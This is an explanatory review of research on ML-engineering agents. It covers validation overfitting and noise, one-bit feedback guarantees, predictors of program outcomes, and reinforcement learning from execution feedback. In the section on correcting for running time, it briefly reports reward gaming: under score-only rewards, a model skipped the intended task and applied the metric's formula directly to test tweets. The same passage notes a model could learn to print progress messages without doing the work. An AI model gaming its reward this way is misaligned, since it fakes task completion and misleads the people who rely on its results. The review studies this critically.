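Without the evaluation protocol, AIRA2 was 15.0 points worse after 24 hours and 19.7 points worse after 72, according to the paper's table. (The paper's text gives the differences as 13.0 and 18.4 points.) The agents that reported their own scores made no progress in the last two days. With the protocol, the submitted program was only about four points worse than the one oracle selection would have picked.

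The coding agents mattered less. Their advantage over single-reply operators shrank from 5.5 points after three hours to 2.3 after 72, and with three runs per task, differences this small could be due to chance. Hambardzumyan and colleagues think that interaction mainly saves time. A single-reply operator can't inspect an error and try again, but the harness passes the program's output to the next operator, which can continue from there, so the simpler system catches up after enough rounds. This may also explain why Brilliantov and colleagues found a much larger benefit from interactive tools. Their Chat condition stopped at the first valid submission, so it had no later rounds to catch up.

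### Was the earlier "overfitting" really noise?

Earlier studies had found that long searches can make an agent worse. Toledo and colleagues ran three agents for 90 hours, with ten runs per task. AIDE's medal rate levelled off, and the tree-search agent's rate started to fall after about 50 hours. Greedy search with the new operators reached about 53% and then declined too. Judging by the agents' validation scores, their medal rates should have kept rising. The researchers attributed the discrepancy to overfitting.

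Hambardzumyan and colleagues, a team that includes many of the same people, now blame evaluation noise instead. Their best evidence is that AIRA2's test results kept improving over 72 hours with the same search data, even when the researchers chose the final program by its score on that data. Choosing it with the untouched data made hardly any difference. If AIRA2 had been fitting its programs to the search data, its test results should have declined, and choosing with the untouched data should have yielded noticeably better programs.

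Noise in the validation score can make a longer search produce a worse result, but only if some of the errors are large. If every program's score has a random error of about the same size, a higher score is still weak evidence of a better program, so additional attempts help less and less but do no harm on average. Bugs can cause much larger errors. If one program in 200 has a bug that produces a perfect score, a search through 50 programs has a 22% chance of including one, while a search through 500 has a 92% chance. The longer search is then more likely to end with a worthless submission, even though no program has been tuned to the validation data.

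AIRA2's medals also suggest occasional large errors. After 24 hours, the version without the protocol had won gold in 30.7% of attempts, close to the complete version's 32.2%, but its average percentile rank was 15 points lower. Small random errors on every task would probably have reduced the share of golds more, so a few very bad choices seem more likely. However, some tasks may be so easy that almost any submission wins gold.

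The evidence does not rule out real overfitting in the earlier agents. An agent that splits the data itself has the validation labels, so its program can use the validation rows to set a decision threshold, weight the models in an average or decide when to stop training, and then report a score on the same rows. AIRA2's protocol prevents this by hiding the labels, and it also reduces noise. Because the researchers removed the whole protocol at once, their experiment can't separate the two effects.

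Some of the protocol's benefit may come from faster experiments. The version without the protocol was already 16.5 points behind after three hours, so most of its disadvantage did not come from a slow decline. Faulty scores can do harm early, but so can slow validation. An agent that uses five-fold cross-validation has to train five models to get one score, while AIRA2 needs only one. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that true overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

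### Feedback of one bit

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, more directly tested the effect of reusing validation data by limiting how much an agent could learn about it. Five of their eight datasets are for classification, and cover census incomes, synthetic gene data, sentence sentiment and two collections of photographs. With the other three, the agent trains an image generator, a language model or a model that predicts which chatbot reply people prefer.

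The agent was Claude Opus running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It trained models on the training data and submitted them to the harness, which scored them on validation data that the agent could not open. A separate holdout set, which had no influence on the run, showed how well the models did on new cases.

In the normal condition, the agent saw the numerical validation score of each model. In the other condition, it received a single bit:

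1. The researchers fix a maximum number of submissions, $T$, and a maximum number of improvements, $K$.
2. The agent trains a model and submits it.
3. The harness computes the model's validation score and compares it with the best so far.
4. If the new score is better, the harness stores the model as the new best and replies "improved". Otherwise it replies "not improved".
5. The agent uses the reply to decide what to try next. The run ends after $T$ submissions or $K$ improvements, and the result is the stored model.

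The procedure is a variant of the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed in 2015 for competition leaderboards. The original returns a rounded score each time a submission improves on the previous best.

On the holdout data for all eight datasets, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with numerical scores, over three runs per condition. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents mostly choose between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. It also helps that the harness keeps track of the best model, so the agent does not need the exact score to do so.

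The numerical scores did no visible harm either. Some of those runs lasted several hundred rounds, and validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets.

### What one-bit feedback guarantees

One-bit feedback comes with a mathematical guarantee because it limits how many models the validation data could lead the agent to choose. If we fix the training data and the agent's random choices, the agent's behaviour depends only on the replies it gets. Each possible sequence of replies then leads to one model, so in principle we could list all the possible models before looking at the validation data.

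The list is short enough to be useful. The first reply is always "improved", because there is no earlier model to beat. For the model stored at improvement number $j$, the other $j-1$ improvements can fall anywhere among the remaining $T-1$ submissions. The number of possibilities is at most

$$N_j=\binom{T-1}{j-1}.$$

For any one model on the list, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its accuracy on $n$ validation cases is likely to be from its true accuracy. The probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one of the $N_j$ models has such an error is at most $N_j$ times as large. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta_j$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

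$$\varepsilon_j=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}.$$

Bertran and colleagues set $T=50$ and $K=7$ and allowed a total failure probability of 5%, divided equally among the seven possible improvements. With 5,000 validation cases, the first stored model has $N_1=1$, and its true accuracy lies within 2.4 percentage points of its validation accuracy. For the seventh, $N_7$ is about 14 million, but the margin grows only to 4.7 points because the formula takes the logarithm of $N_j$. With 95% probability, the margins hold for all stored models at once.

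Numerical scores give the agent much more information. An accuracy measured on 5,000 cases can take 5,001 values, so 50 submissions allow $5001^{50}$ possible sequences of scores. The same argument would give a margin of about 21 points, so it can't rule out an error that large, though an agent with numerical scores won't necessarily make one.

For classification, a more precise inequality reduces the margins to 0.6 to 2.5 points, depending on the dataset and the stored model. Validation and holdout accuracy actually differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points. The margins are narrow enough that, in some runs, the interval for the best model lies entirely above the interval for an early one, which confirms real progress.

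The guarantee depends on three conditions. The researchers must fix $T$ and $K$ before the run. The validation data must come from the same distribution as the cases that matter, so the guarantee would not cover a competition whose test data come from a later period. And the agent must have no other information about the validation data. A language model that had memorised some of it during its own training would break this condition.

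### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

Bertran and colleagues also asked how much information about the validation data ends up in the final solution. After a run with numerical scores, a second agent read the full record and compressed the best strategy into at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent then tried to reproduce the result from only this text and the training data. This process should remove any advantage that came from details of the validation rows.

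The short descriptions list a few technical choices. One for classifying photographs starts "VGG-style CNN with BatchNorm, channels 32,32,64,64", which names a familiar kind of network and its size. For the language model, a 16-token description was enough to match the original result, but an 8-token one was not.

The researchers tried this for all 41 models that had set a new best score. With either length of text, 38 of the 41 reproductions came within 5% of the original validation score. The three failures were on the two photograph collections.

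The 5% limit is easy to meet on some datasets. On the sentiment task, the agents with one-bit feedback reached 94.3% accuracy, and an agent given an empty text scored 91.1% on the holdout data, which is within 5% of that. Passing the test there is weak evidence that the text conveyed the strategy. The gene data provide better evidence, because an agent given an empty text scored only 61.8%, while the one-bit agents reached 74.9%.

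### Agents with access to the validation labels

Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting to see what it would look like. They gave the agents the validation examples with their labels and told them that their only goal was to maximise the validation score. For five of the eight datasets, they also used much smaller validation sets, such as 200 photographs instead of 5,000. In two of those, they changed about a tenth of the labels at random, which rewards memorising individual answers.

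Under these conditions, some agents mixed the validation data into the training set, and others trained on it alone in a final phase. The researchers examined 102 models that had set a new best validation score, and 38 of them scored more than 10% better on the validation data than on the holdout data.

These advantages did not carry over when agents reproduced the models from short descriptions. Agents given 128-token texts and no validation data did about as well as the originals had done on the holdout data. The researchers used this to test for overfitting, flagging any model whose validation score was more than 5% better than its reproduction's. The test caught all 38 overfitted models and wrongly flagged 6 of the other 64.

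The experiment changed the instructions and the access to labels together, and often the size of the validation set too, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't isolate the effect of using a score repeatedly, because the agents trained on the labels, which would inflate the score after a single attempt.

Training on validation data is a problem only if the agent goes on using scores from those rows. In the Titanic session described at the beginning, the agent retrained its chosen model on all 891 passengers before submitting, which is good practice because the final model gets more data.

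### When each cause matters most

The studies tested different conditions, so their findings on whether long searches overfit may not conflict. AIRA2 and the agents of Bertran and colleagues could not see the validation labels, and a separate program computed their scores. For both, heavy reuse of the same validation data caused little overfitting. The same seems to be true of people. A 2019 analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, which Bertran and colleagues cite, found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the public leaderboard.

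When agents write their own scoring code, as in the 90-hour runs of Toledo and colleagues, scores that are wrong or can't be compared with each other are more likely to mislead them, and the risk grows with the number of programs. The experiments of Bertran and colleagues can't measure how common these faults are, because their harness did the scoring in every condition.

It is less clear why AIRA2 gained so much from hidden validation data when Brilliantov and colleagues saw no improvement from a similar change. One possible reason is that their sessions produced only a few candidates in 12 hours and did not build on each other's scores, so a faulty score could affect the final choice but not the rest of the search. GLM 5.2 may also write more reliable validation code than the agents in the AIRA2 experiment did. Neither explanation has been tested.

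Deliberate exploitation is a greater risk when an agent has the labels and is told to put the validation score above everything else. On MLE-bench, agents normally have the validation labels, but they also have a reason to keep the score accurate. Only the test result counts, and an inflated validation score would lead them to submit the wrong program.

Luck matters most when there are few validation rows, and hiding the labels does not remove it. Outside the stress test, the validation sets of Bertran and colleagues had at least 5,000 examples, but many Kaggle datasets are much smaller. On the Titanic data, AIRA2's protocol would leave 89 passengers for the search and 89 for the final choice. An accuracy of 0.8 measured on 89 passengers has a standard error of 0.04. Five-fold cross-validation would use all 891 passengers and reduce the standard error to about 0.013. For a dataset of that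 size, cross-validation could be a more reliable way to choose between programs than AIRA2's hidden sets, provided that the harness checks the cross-validation code for bugs or runs the cross-validation itself.

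## Can predicted results replace real runs?

A training run can take hours, while a language model can guess the result in seconds. *DSWorld* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports that on MLE-bench, ML-Master spends over 86% of its execution time training models. An agent that could predict which programs will crash or score badly could skip those runs and try more ideas in the same time.

Even an ideal predictor would make some errors, because the same program can score differently each time it trains a model. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose experiments, estimates this unavoidable error by running 24 experiments nine times each.

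### Choosing the better of two programs

Zheng and colleagues tested whether a language model can tell which of two programs will get the better test score. They took 895 working programs that two agents, AIDE and AutoMind, wrote for 26 MLE-bench tasks. They then paired programs written for the same task and discarded pairs whose scores were too close, which left 18,438 comparisons.

The model sees both programs, the task description and a report on the data. To produce the report, GPT-5.1 first writes a script that computes statistics about the dataset. After a person checks that the script ran without errors, GPT-5.1 describes what the results mean for modelling. It is told not to recommend a particular model.

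| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% |
| Choosing the more complex program | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 61.5% |
| Validation scores from real runs | 72.2% |

By the rough calculation used earlier for validation scores, picking the program with the best predicted result would achieve about 35% of the possible improvement over an average program, compared with 64% for picking by validation score.

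The written data report accounted for less than half of DeepSeek's advantage over guessing. On a subset of 2,292 pairs, DeepSeek was right 56.7% of the time with only the task description and the code, 59.0% with raw statistics added and 61.3% with the written report. With information about an unrelated dataset, it was right 56.8% of the time, so the benefit came from facts about the right data. In one case, the report showed that a dataset had only about 5,500 examples. DeepSeek predicted that a large neural network would overfit and correctly chose gradient-boosted trees, while human judges preferred the network.

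Among tasks with more than a handful of pairs, accuracy ranged from 38.7% on predicting forest types to 76.4% on matching patent phrases. The 275 forest pairs come from just 24 programs, so misjudging a few programs could explain the worse-than-chance result. Because the same programs appear in many pairs, the overall accuracy is also less certain than it would be with 18,438 independent comparisons.

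When DeepSeek ranked five programs at once, its first choice was the best one 31.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The correlation between its ranking and the true one stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 for lists of two to five programs, so it ranked them about equally poorly at every length, although Zheng and colleagues conclude that it can't rank longer lists consistently.

Yang and colleagues tested five models on the same benchmark and measured accuracies from 49.2% to 53.9%. The best model, a version of DeepSeek-V3.2, may have answered without extended reasoning. Answering that way reduced accuracy to 55.9% in Zheng and colleagues' experiments. A lack of extended reasoning can't fully explain the low accuracy, though, because the reasoning model o4-mini reached only 51.4%.

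Newer models did better on a different set of 1,000 pairs in *AI Research Preference Models*. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly 64.7% to 67.4% of the time. They could also see earlier programs from the same search with their validation scores, and they chose better when they saw more of these programs.

Training seems to help more with predicting errors than with predicting quality. Yang and colleagues trained a model, DSWorld, on about 8,000 examples of data-science operations and their results. It identified the type of error in 92.2% of cases, compared with 58.5% for the best untrained model, but chose the better of two programs only 51.8% of the time. Better training data might improve predictions of quality. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy for a small model trained on pairs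 of research ideas, although comparing ideas is a different task from comparing finished programs.

### ForeAgent

Zheng and colleagues used these predictions in ForeAgent, an agent that changes how AIDE improves a program. ForeAgent writes ten candidate revisions instead of one. DeepSeek then compares them in pairs, with a confidence threshold of 0.7, and ForeAgent runs only the winner.

The paper compared ForeAgent with AIDE on five scientific tasks, with three 12-hour runs of each. It reports that ForeAgent was 6% better and reached peak performance six times faster, although individual training runs were no faster.

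The 6% is a relative improvement in the share of human contestants beaten, which rose from 69.5% to 73.9%, or 4.4 percentage points. About four-fifths of that gain came from the cactus competition, where ForeAgent beat 87.7% of contestants and AIDE beat 69.8%. That leaderboard is crowded, so the gap may reflect only a tiny difference in score. Of the other four tasks, ForeAgent did better on one, slightly worse on one and about the same on two.

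A version that ran the best two candidates at each step beat 64.2% of contestants, fewer than AIDE did. Zheng and colleagues think the extra runs exposed the agent to more misleading validation scores. But with five tasks and three runs each, chance could also explain much of the difference.

The success rate of individual revisions is better evidence that the predictions helped. ForeAgent's attempts to improve a program raised its hidden test score 53.5% of the time, compared with 30.4% for AIDE.

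### Predicting the full output

A prediction that one program is better than another doesn't help an agent repair a crash. Ko and colleagues therefore trained a model, MLE-World, to predict what a program will print, including any error trace. The model is small by current standards, with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

The training data came from running AIDE with five backbone models on 17 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks. It contains 497,056 programs with their results. More than half of the programs crashed, and another 7% ran out of time.

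MLE-World reads the program, the installed software versions, a summary of the data and the time limit. It then predicts four things in order:

1. The type of error, if any
2. The printed output, such as an error trace or training log
3. The validation score
4. Whether the program will write a submission file

Ko and colleagues tested the model on 1,700 new programs, 100 for each task, after excluding any that closely resembled a training program. They also tested two ways of predicting results from the training data without a model. One gives the most common error type and the median score for the task, and the other copies the result of the most similar training program.

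| Method | Printed output | Type of error | Validation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, prompted | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Typical result for the task | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |
| Result of the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |

A predicted output can count as correct without matching the real one word for word. For failed runs, a language model judges whether the predicted and real error traces would lead an agent to the same repair. For successful runs, the main scores in the two outputs must be within 15% of each other. The judge model agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases.

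MLE-World was most accurate when the cause of a failure was visible in the code. It identified every syntax error, but only 62% of the programs that ran out of time or were interrupted.

The validation-score result is less impressive given that copying a typical score for the task was right 55.2% of the time. A prediction also counts as correct if it is within 5% of the real score, and in the toxic-comments competition this margin is far wider than the gap between an average entry and a gold medal. A model could therefore do well on this measure without being able to tell which of two good programs is better.

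### When to run the program for real

MLE-World first outputs a single token, chosen from 82 possibilities, that names the type of error it predicts or "none". The probability it gives that token serves as its confidence. For example, if it gives "none" a probability of 0.70, it predicts success with a confidence of 0.70. Its predictions were more accurate when its confidence was higher.

The agent uses this confidence to decide whether to run a program or accept the predicted output:

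- It never runs a program that MLE-World expects to time out.
- It always runs a program whose predicted score would be a new best.
- It runs any other predicted success if the confidence is below 0.50.
- It runs any other predicted failure if the confidence is below 0.56 or 0.83, depending on the search method.

Predicted successes and failures have different thresholds because their runs take different amounts of time. Predicted successes ran for a median of 115 seconds, so skipping them saves the most time. Predicted failures usually crashed within about three seconds, so the agent can run more of them to get the exact error trace without adding much time.

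The confidence threshold for accepting predicted successes is so low that it filters out almost none of them. On the new test programs, accepting every predicted success with a confidence of at least 0.50 would skip 99.6% of their running time, but 17.8% of the accepted scores would be off by more than 5%. A threshold of 0.90 would skip only 67.7% of the running time and lower that error rate only slightly, to 15.5%. In practice, the agent runs a predicted success mainly when its predicted score would be a new best.

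### Search with predicted results

Ko and colleagues added MLE-World to AIDE, with the small model Qwen3.5-9B as the backbone. At each step, the agent writes four candidate programs, gets their predicted results and settles on one program. They tested five ways of doing this:

- Best-of-N picks the program with the best predicted score.
- UCB also gives a bonus to programs whose outcome is uncertain.
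- Pairwise asks a language model to compare the programs two at a time, using their predicted outputs.
- Sequential revises one program three times, using each predicted output as feedback, and picks the best version.
- Fusion combines ideas from all four programs into a new one.

The table shows average percentile ranks and hours of real execution on the 17 tasks, with three 12-hour runs per task. "Without skipping" means the agent normally runs the program it chooses, and "with skipping" means it follows the confidence rules.

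| Method | Percentile without skipping | Percentile with skipping | Change | Hours without skipping | Hours with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 | – | – | 9.9 | – |
| Sequential | 51.3 | 55.4 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Pairwise | 47.1 | 48.3 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Fusion | 47.5 | 52.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 7.9 | 4.8 |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 | 52.9 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| UCB | 52.1 | 51.1 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 8.9 | 6.2 |

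Even without skipping, all five methods had higher averages than AIDE alone, but the gains are uncertain. UCB had the largest gain, 6.7 points with a standard error of 2.5, and the others ranged from 1.7 ± 2.5 to 5.9 ± 4.1. Only UCB's gain was more than twice its standard error, and as the largest of five, it may be partly due to chance.

Skipping runs saved 30–40% of the execution time, with no sign that it made the results worse. The paper's claimed 22.1% improvement is again a relative figure, based on the highest score in the table, 55.4, which is 10 percentile points above AIDE's. Ko and colleagues had chosen the confidence thresholds in a three-hour trial on the same 17 tasks, which may favour the versions with skipping.

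Some of the time savings would have been possible without the confidence scores. In an eight-hour test with Best-of-N, Ko and colleagues replaced the confidence rule with a coin toss but kept the other rules, such as always running any candidate predicted to be the best so far. Execution took 4.5 hours with the confidence rule and 5.5 hours with the coin toss, and the final percentiles were almost the same.

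A test of single steps shows more clearly how the predictions help. Ko and colleagues took 153 points from earlier searches, wrote four new programs at each and ran them all. Picking one at random gave an average percentile of 10.9, because only 26% of the programs produced a valid submission. Picking at random among the programs that MLE-World expected to work raised the percentile to 16.4 and the share of valid submissions to 42%. Picking the one with the best predicted score instead raised the percentile by only another 0.7 (standard error 0.8). MLE-World therefore helped mainly by screening out programs that would fail. DSWorld was similarly good at predicting errors but poor at comparing programs.

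Predicted outputs also helped the agent write a better program. The fused program reached an average percentile of 14.0 when the agent saw only the code of the four candidates, 20.6 when it also saw their predicted outputs, and 20.4 when it saw the real outputs instead. The uncertainty is too large to conclude that predicted outputs are as good as real ones, and the experiment tested only a single step, so it can't show whether errors build up over a long search.

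### New tasks and stronger agents

All these searches used tasks from MLE-World's training data. The programs were new, but the model had been trained on results from thousands of others for the same competition. AIDE on its own had no access to those results, and Ko and colleagues did not test a version that could look them up. Some of MLE-World's advantage may therefore come from training on the same tasks.

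On 300 programs from three tasks outside its training data, MLE-World predicted the printed output with 53.3% accuracy. This was better than DeepSeek's 42.1%, but far below its own 77.9% on familiar tasks. DeepSeek was slightly better at naming the type of error, with 63.7% against 60.3%. Most of these programs failed, so the test provides little evidence about predicting the scores of successful programs on a new task. Ko and colleagues did not run a search on these tasks.

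The benefit may also be smaller for a stronger backbone. In earlier eight-hour runs with Qwen3.5-9B, 84% of the programs that AIDE ran crashed, and programs that timed out took up half of the execution time. A backbone that makes fewer mistakes would leave fewer failing programs for MLE-World to screen out.

In those eight-hour runs, AIDE executed about 145 programs in 6.7 hours. At that rate, executing the half a million programs in the training data would take about 23,000 hours. Training a predictor this way therefore makes most sense for a team that already has the logs or expects to run many more searches on the same tasks.

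Predictions can't replace the last run, because the agent has to submit the model's answers for the test data and MLE-World predicts only what the program will print. Ko and colleagues also chose each final submission by its real validation score.

### Short trial runs

An agent can also train a cheap version of each program and save full runs for the most promising ones. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ArchPilot*, describe an agent that trains each candidate for one pass over 10% of the data. It then measures performance on normal validation data, on data with added noise and on data with some features hidden. With the three results $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ arranged so that higher is better, the program's score is

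$$s=\lambda_1x_1+\lambda_2x_2+\lambda_3x_3,$$

where the weights $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are at least 0 and add up to 1. Once ArchPilot has fully trained at least five programs, it adjusts the weights so that the cheap scores better match the full validation scores. If the weights change enough, it rescores all the programs and restarts the search from the best ones. Near the end of its time, it uses only full runs.

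Yuan and colleagues compared ArchPilot with AIDE and ML-Master on all 75 MLE-bench tasks, with GPT-4.1 as the underlying model and 2.5 processor-hours per task. ArchPilot beat an average of 39% of human teams, ML-Master 35% and AIDE 30%. ArchPilot won 14 medals and the other two won 13 each. The researchers did not test ArchPilot without the short training runs, so its small lead could have other causes. Short runs may also favour models that learn quickly over those that end up better.

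*AI Research Preference Models* measured how much trial runs improve an agent's choices. An agent ran small experiments on two candidate programs, and a language model then picked one. With five minutes of experiments, the choice was right 78.5% of the time, compared with at most 67.4% for a single model that only read the code and the search history. Accuracy rose to 82.8% with 30 minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Experiments on the full dataset gave more reliable results than experiments on a sample, so ArchPilot's runs on 10% of the data may be less reliable.

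The researchers then added both kinds of selection to AIRA-dojo and tested it on AIRS-Bench, with ten 24-hour runs per task. The agent wrote 15 candidates at each step and fully ran only one. On a scale where 1 matches the best published result, choosing at random scored 0.684, choosing by reading scored 0.711 and choosing after five-minute experiments scored 0.729. Running all 15 candidates and keeping the one with the best validation score reached 0.748, but only because the researchers did not count the time spent running the other 14.

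Both selection methods took about 15 hours to reach the score that random choice reached in 24. The trial runs slowed the agent at first because they used the same processor, but they gave the higher average score of the two methods by the end of the 24 hours. On a randomly chosen task, a run with either method had about a 59% chance of beating a run with random choice. Both improvements were only just statistically significant, with 95% intervals that started barely above 50%.

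## Can models be trained on execution feedback?

In the agents described so far, the backbone doesn't change. A day-long run may show that large neural networks overfit a small dataset, but the next run starts without that lesson unless the harness stores it. Developers can instead run the backbone's programs, turn the results into rewards, and adjust the backbone so that it becomes more likely to write programs like the best ones. Several teams have done this since 2025, and their models usually win more medals afterwards, in a few cases at least twice as many.

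Models can be trained on execution feedback in two main ways. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the text of selected agent runs, often those of a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes those that earned high rewards more likely and the others less likely.

A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, has the model write several programs for the same task and compares them with each other. If the rewards have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a program with reward $r_i$ gets the weight

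$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

A positive weight makes the program more likely. Rewards of 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.6 give weights of about −0.8, −0.8, 0 and 1.6. If all four programs crash, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them.

Small models often write programs that crash, so many attempts teach them nothing. Rewards are also hard to compare across competitions because each metric has its own scale. Running time is a bigger obstacle. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* measured an average of 196 seconds per program on 60 MLE-bench tasks. One of the training methods below needs 25,600 programs, which would take 58 days at that speed if they ran one after another. Running them in parallel helps, but then the fast programs finish first and can have too much influence on what the model learns.

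### Choosing what to practise

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AceGRPO*, save time by training on single steps instead of whole runs. Each exercise gives the model a task description and, in most cases, an earlier program with its results. The model writes one new program and gets a reward. The training software keeps a pool of such exercises and repeats four steps:

1. It picks eight exercises from the pool.
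2. The model writes eight programs for each, and separate machines run them.
3. GRPO updates the model.
4. Each program becomes the start of a new exercise. If it crashed, the next exercise is to repair it, and otherwise to improve it.

The reward is based on the HumanRank score $s$, the share of human competitors that the program beats, which puts all competitions on one scale. An invalid submission gets 0. When the exercise is to improve a program with score $s_p$, the reward is

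$$R=0.7\,s+0.3\,\max\left(0,\frac{s-s_p}{1-s_p}\right).$$

Going from 0.60 to 0.70 covers a quarter of the remaining distance, so the reward is $0.49+0.075=0.565$. The second term seems to matter, since without it the medal rate after 200 updates was 19.7%, lower than before training.

Many exercises in the pool are too easy or too hard to teach the model anything. The software therefore gives each one a priority, based on the mean and standard deviation of its latest eight rewards:

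$$P=\sigma\,(1-\mu).$$

If all eight programs crash, $\sigma$ is 0 and so is the priority. If four fail and four earn 0.6, both $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are 0.3 and the priority is 0.21. Once the pool is full, the chance of picking an exercise is proportional to $e^{P/0.1}$, so an exercise with priority 0.21 is about eight times as likely to be picked as one with priority 0. The software also avoids exercises it has used recently.

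Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 30-billion-parameter model, on 134 competitions from MLE-Dojo, after removing the 68 that also appear in MLE-bench. Training took two days and used 16 H200 processors for the model and 80 smaller graphics cards to run its programs. They then tested it three times on MLE-bench Lite, with 12 hours per task.

| Version | Medal rate | HumanRank |
|---|---|---|
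| Before training | 27.3% | 48.8 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.9% | 55.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.4% | 57.8 |
| AceGRPO without priorities | 42.7% | 62.7 |
| AceGRPO without the growing pool | 45.5% | 65.8 |
| AceGRPO | 51.5% | 71.1 |

The trained model did better than the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (39.4%) and came close to GPT-5.2 (56.1%). Supervised learning on 14,000 examples from AceGRPO's own training gave less than half of the improvement. The evidence for the separate parts is weaker, because AceGRPO's medal rate had a standard deviation of 8.6 points between runs. Chance could therefore explain the drops of six and nine points from removing the pool or the priorities.

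### Shrinking the tasks

*Synthetic Sandbox*, from Meta, reduces the running time itself by using tiny datasets. The researchers had language models create new tasks, using 60 MLE-bench tasks outside Lite as patterns, because cutting down real Kaggle datasets would have made the human leaderboards useless for comparison and still left few tasks. One model moves the structure of a real task to a new subject and defines a hidden rule that links the inputs to the labels. Others write the task description, the grading program and the code that generates the data.

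For example, a competition on recognising animals in photographs became a task on grading road damage, with 147 artificial images blurred as if taken from a moving car. Automatic checks reduced 1,200 such tasks to 912, of which 848 were used for training. Most tasks have 120 to 150 examples, and the average running time fell from 196 to 14 seconds.

At that speed, the researchers could apply GRPO to whole runs of up to 20 turns. The reward adds up points for milestones, so a model that never reaches gold still learns something. A run earns up to 0.1 for writing its reasoning in the right format and 0.3 for a valid submission, plus 0.1 for passing the median threshold, 0.2 for bronze, 0.2 for silver and 0.1 for gold. The researchers' 30-billion-parameter model won medals in six of the 22 Lite competitions when trained with this reward, compared with three when the reward gave 0.9 for gold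 and nothing for the other results.

Before training, this model had also won three medals. The 14-billion-parameter version went from four to five, and the 8-billion one from three to five. These counts are very small and apparently come from one run each. The paper's claimed improvement of 20% to 67% over supervised fine-tuning amounts to one or two more medals per model. The harness also had a tool for scoring submissions, which standard MLE-bench does not offer.

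### Correcting for running time

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a text-classification competition. Because fast programs dominated training, Qwen's programs became faster until it settled on a simple linear model that ran in less than a second and scored 0.64, although slower programs did better.

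Their explanation is that, in a period of length $T$, the number of results from programs of type $x$ is about

$$n_x=\frac{\pi(x)\,T}{\Delta t_x},$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the probability that the model writes such a program and $\Delta t_x$ is its running time. Suppose the model is equally likely to write a linear model that takes 10 seconds and boosted trees that take 100. In 1,000 seconds, the training software gets 50 results from linear models and five from boosted trees. Yang and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each program's effect on the model by its running time, divided by the average for the batch. Fifty results at 10 seconds then count as much as five at 100.

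The formula assumes that the machines divide their time between the two types according to $\pi$. If each machine starts a new program when it finishes one, slow programs arrive later but equally often in the long run. In that case, the bias comes from time limits and from updates that use whichever programs arrive first, and multiplying by the running time could overcorrect. In practice, the correction led the model to boosted trees and a higher score, although its programs still became faster on average during training.

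Yang and colleagues also gave partial credit for failed programs. A second copy of the model, left unchanged by training, inserted print statements that displayed messages such as "loaded data". A complete failure earned −10, each message that appeared added 0.1, and a working program earned its real score. If the model in training had inserted the print statements itself, it could have learned to print the messages without doing the work. Partial credit made learning faster and more reliable. When only the final score counted, the model sometimes avoided the intended task. In the competition on finding the words that express a tweet's sentiment, its program applied the metric's similarity formula directly to the test tweets without training a model.

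After training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AIDE on nine of 12 tasks, including one on which Claude had no valid submission. This comparison strongly favours the small model. Yang and colleagues trained a separate copy on each task for one to three days, used scores from MLE-bench's grader as rewards, and reported the best of 128 final programs. Claude's agent had to choose its submission without test scores. The experiment shows that training can find good solutions to one known competition, but it doesn't test whether the model improved at other competitions.

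Tian and Yang (2026), in *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, reward speed deliberately. A program with score $r$ and running time $\delta$ earns

$$\tilde r=r-\rho\,\delta,$$

where $\rho$ estimates how much reward good earlier programs earned per second. If $\rho$ is 0.01, a score of 0.80 after 5 seconds is worth 0.75, while 0.85 after 20 seconds is worth only 0.65. A program that crashes on its first line would cost almost no time, so the researchers charge every failure the full time limit and give it a score of −10.

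With a 4-billion-parameter model on the Lite tasks, this gave average scores 19.2% better than ordinary reinforcement learning within the same time budget. That average excludes the tasks with the largest and smallest improvements. The method is suited to settings where computing time is scarce. On MLE-bench, an agent has a whole day and only the quality of its submission counts, so a preference for programs that use little computing time could be a disadvantage.

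### Learning from stronger models first

The best results come from combining both kinds of training. *MLExpert* and *Frontis-MA1* both start from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion parameters.

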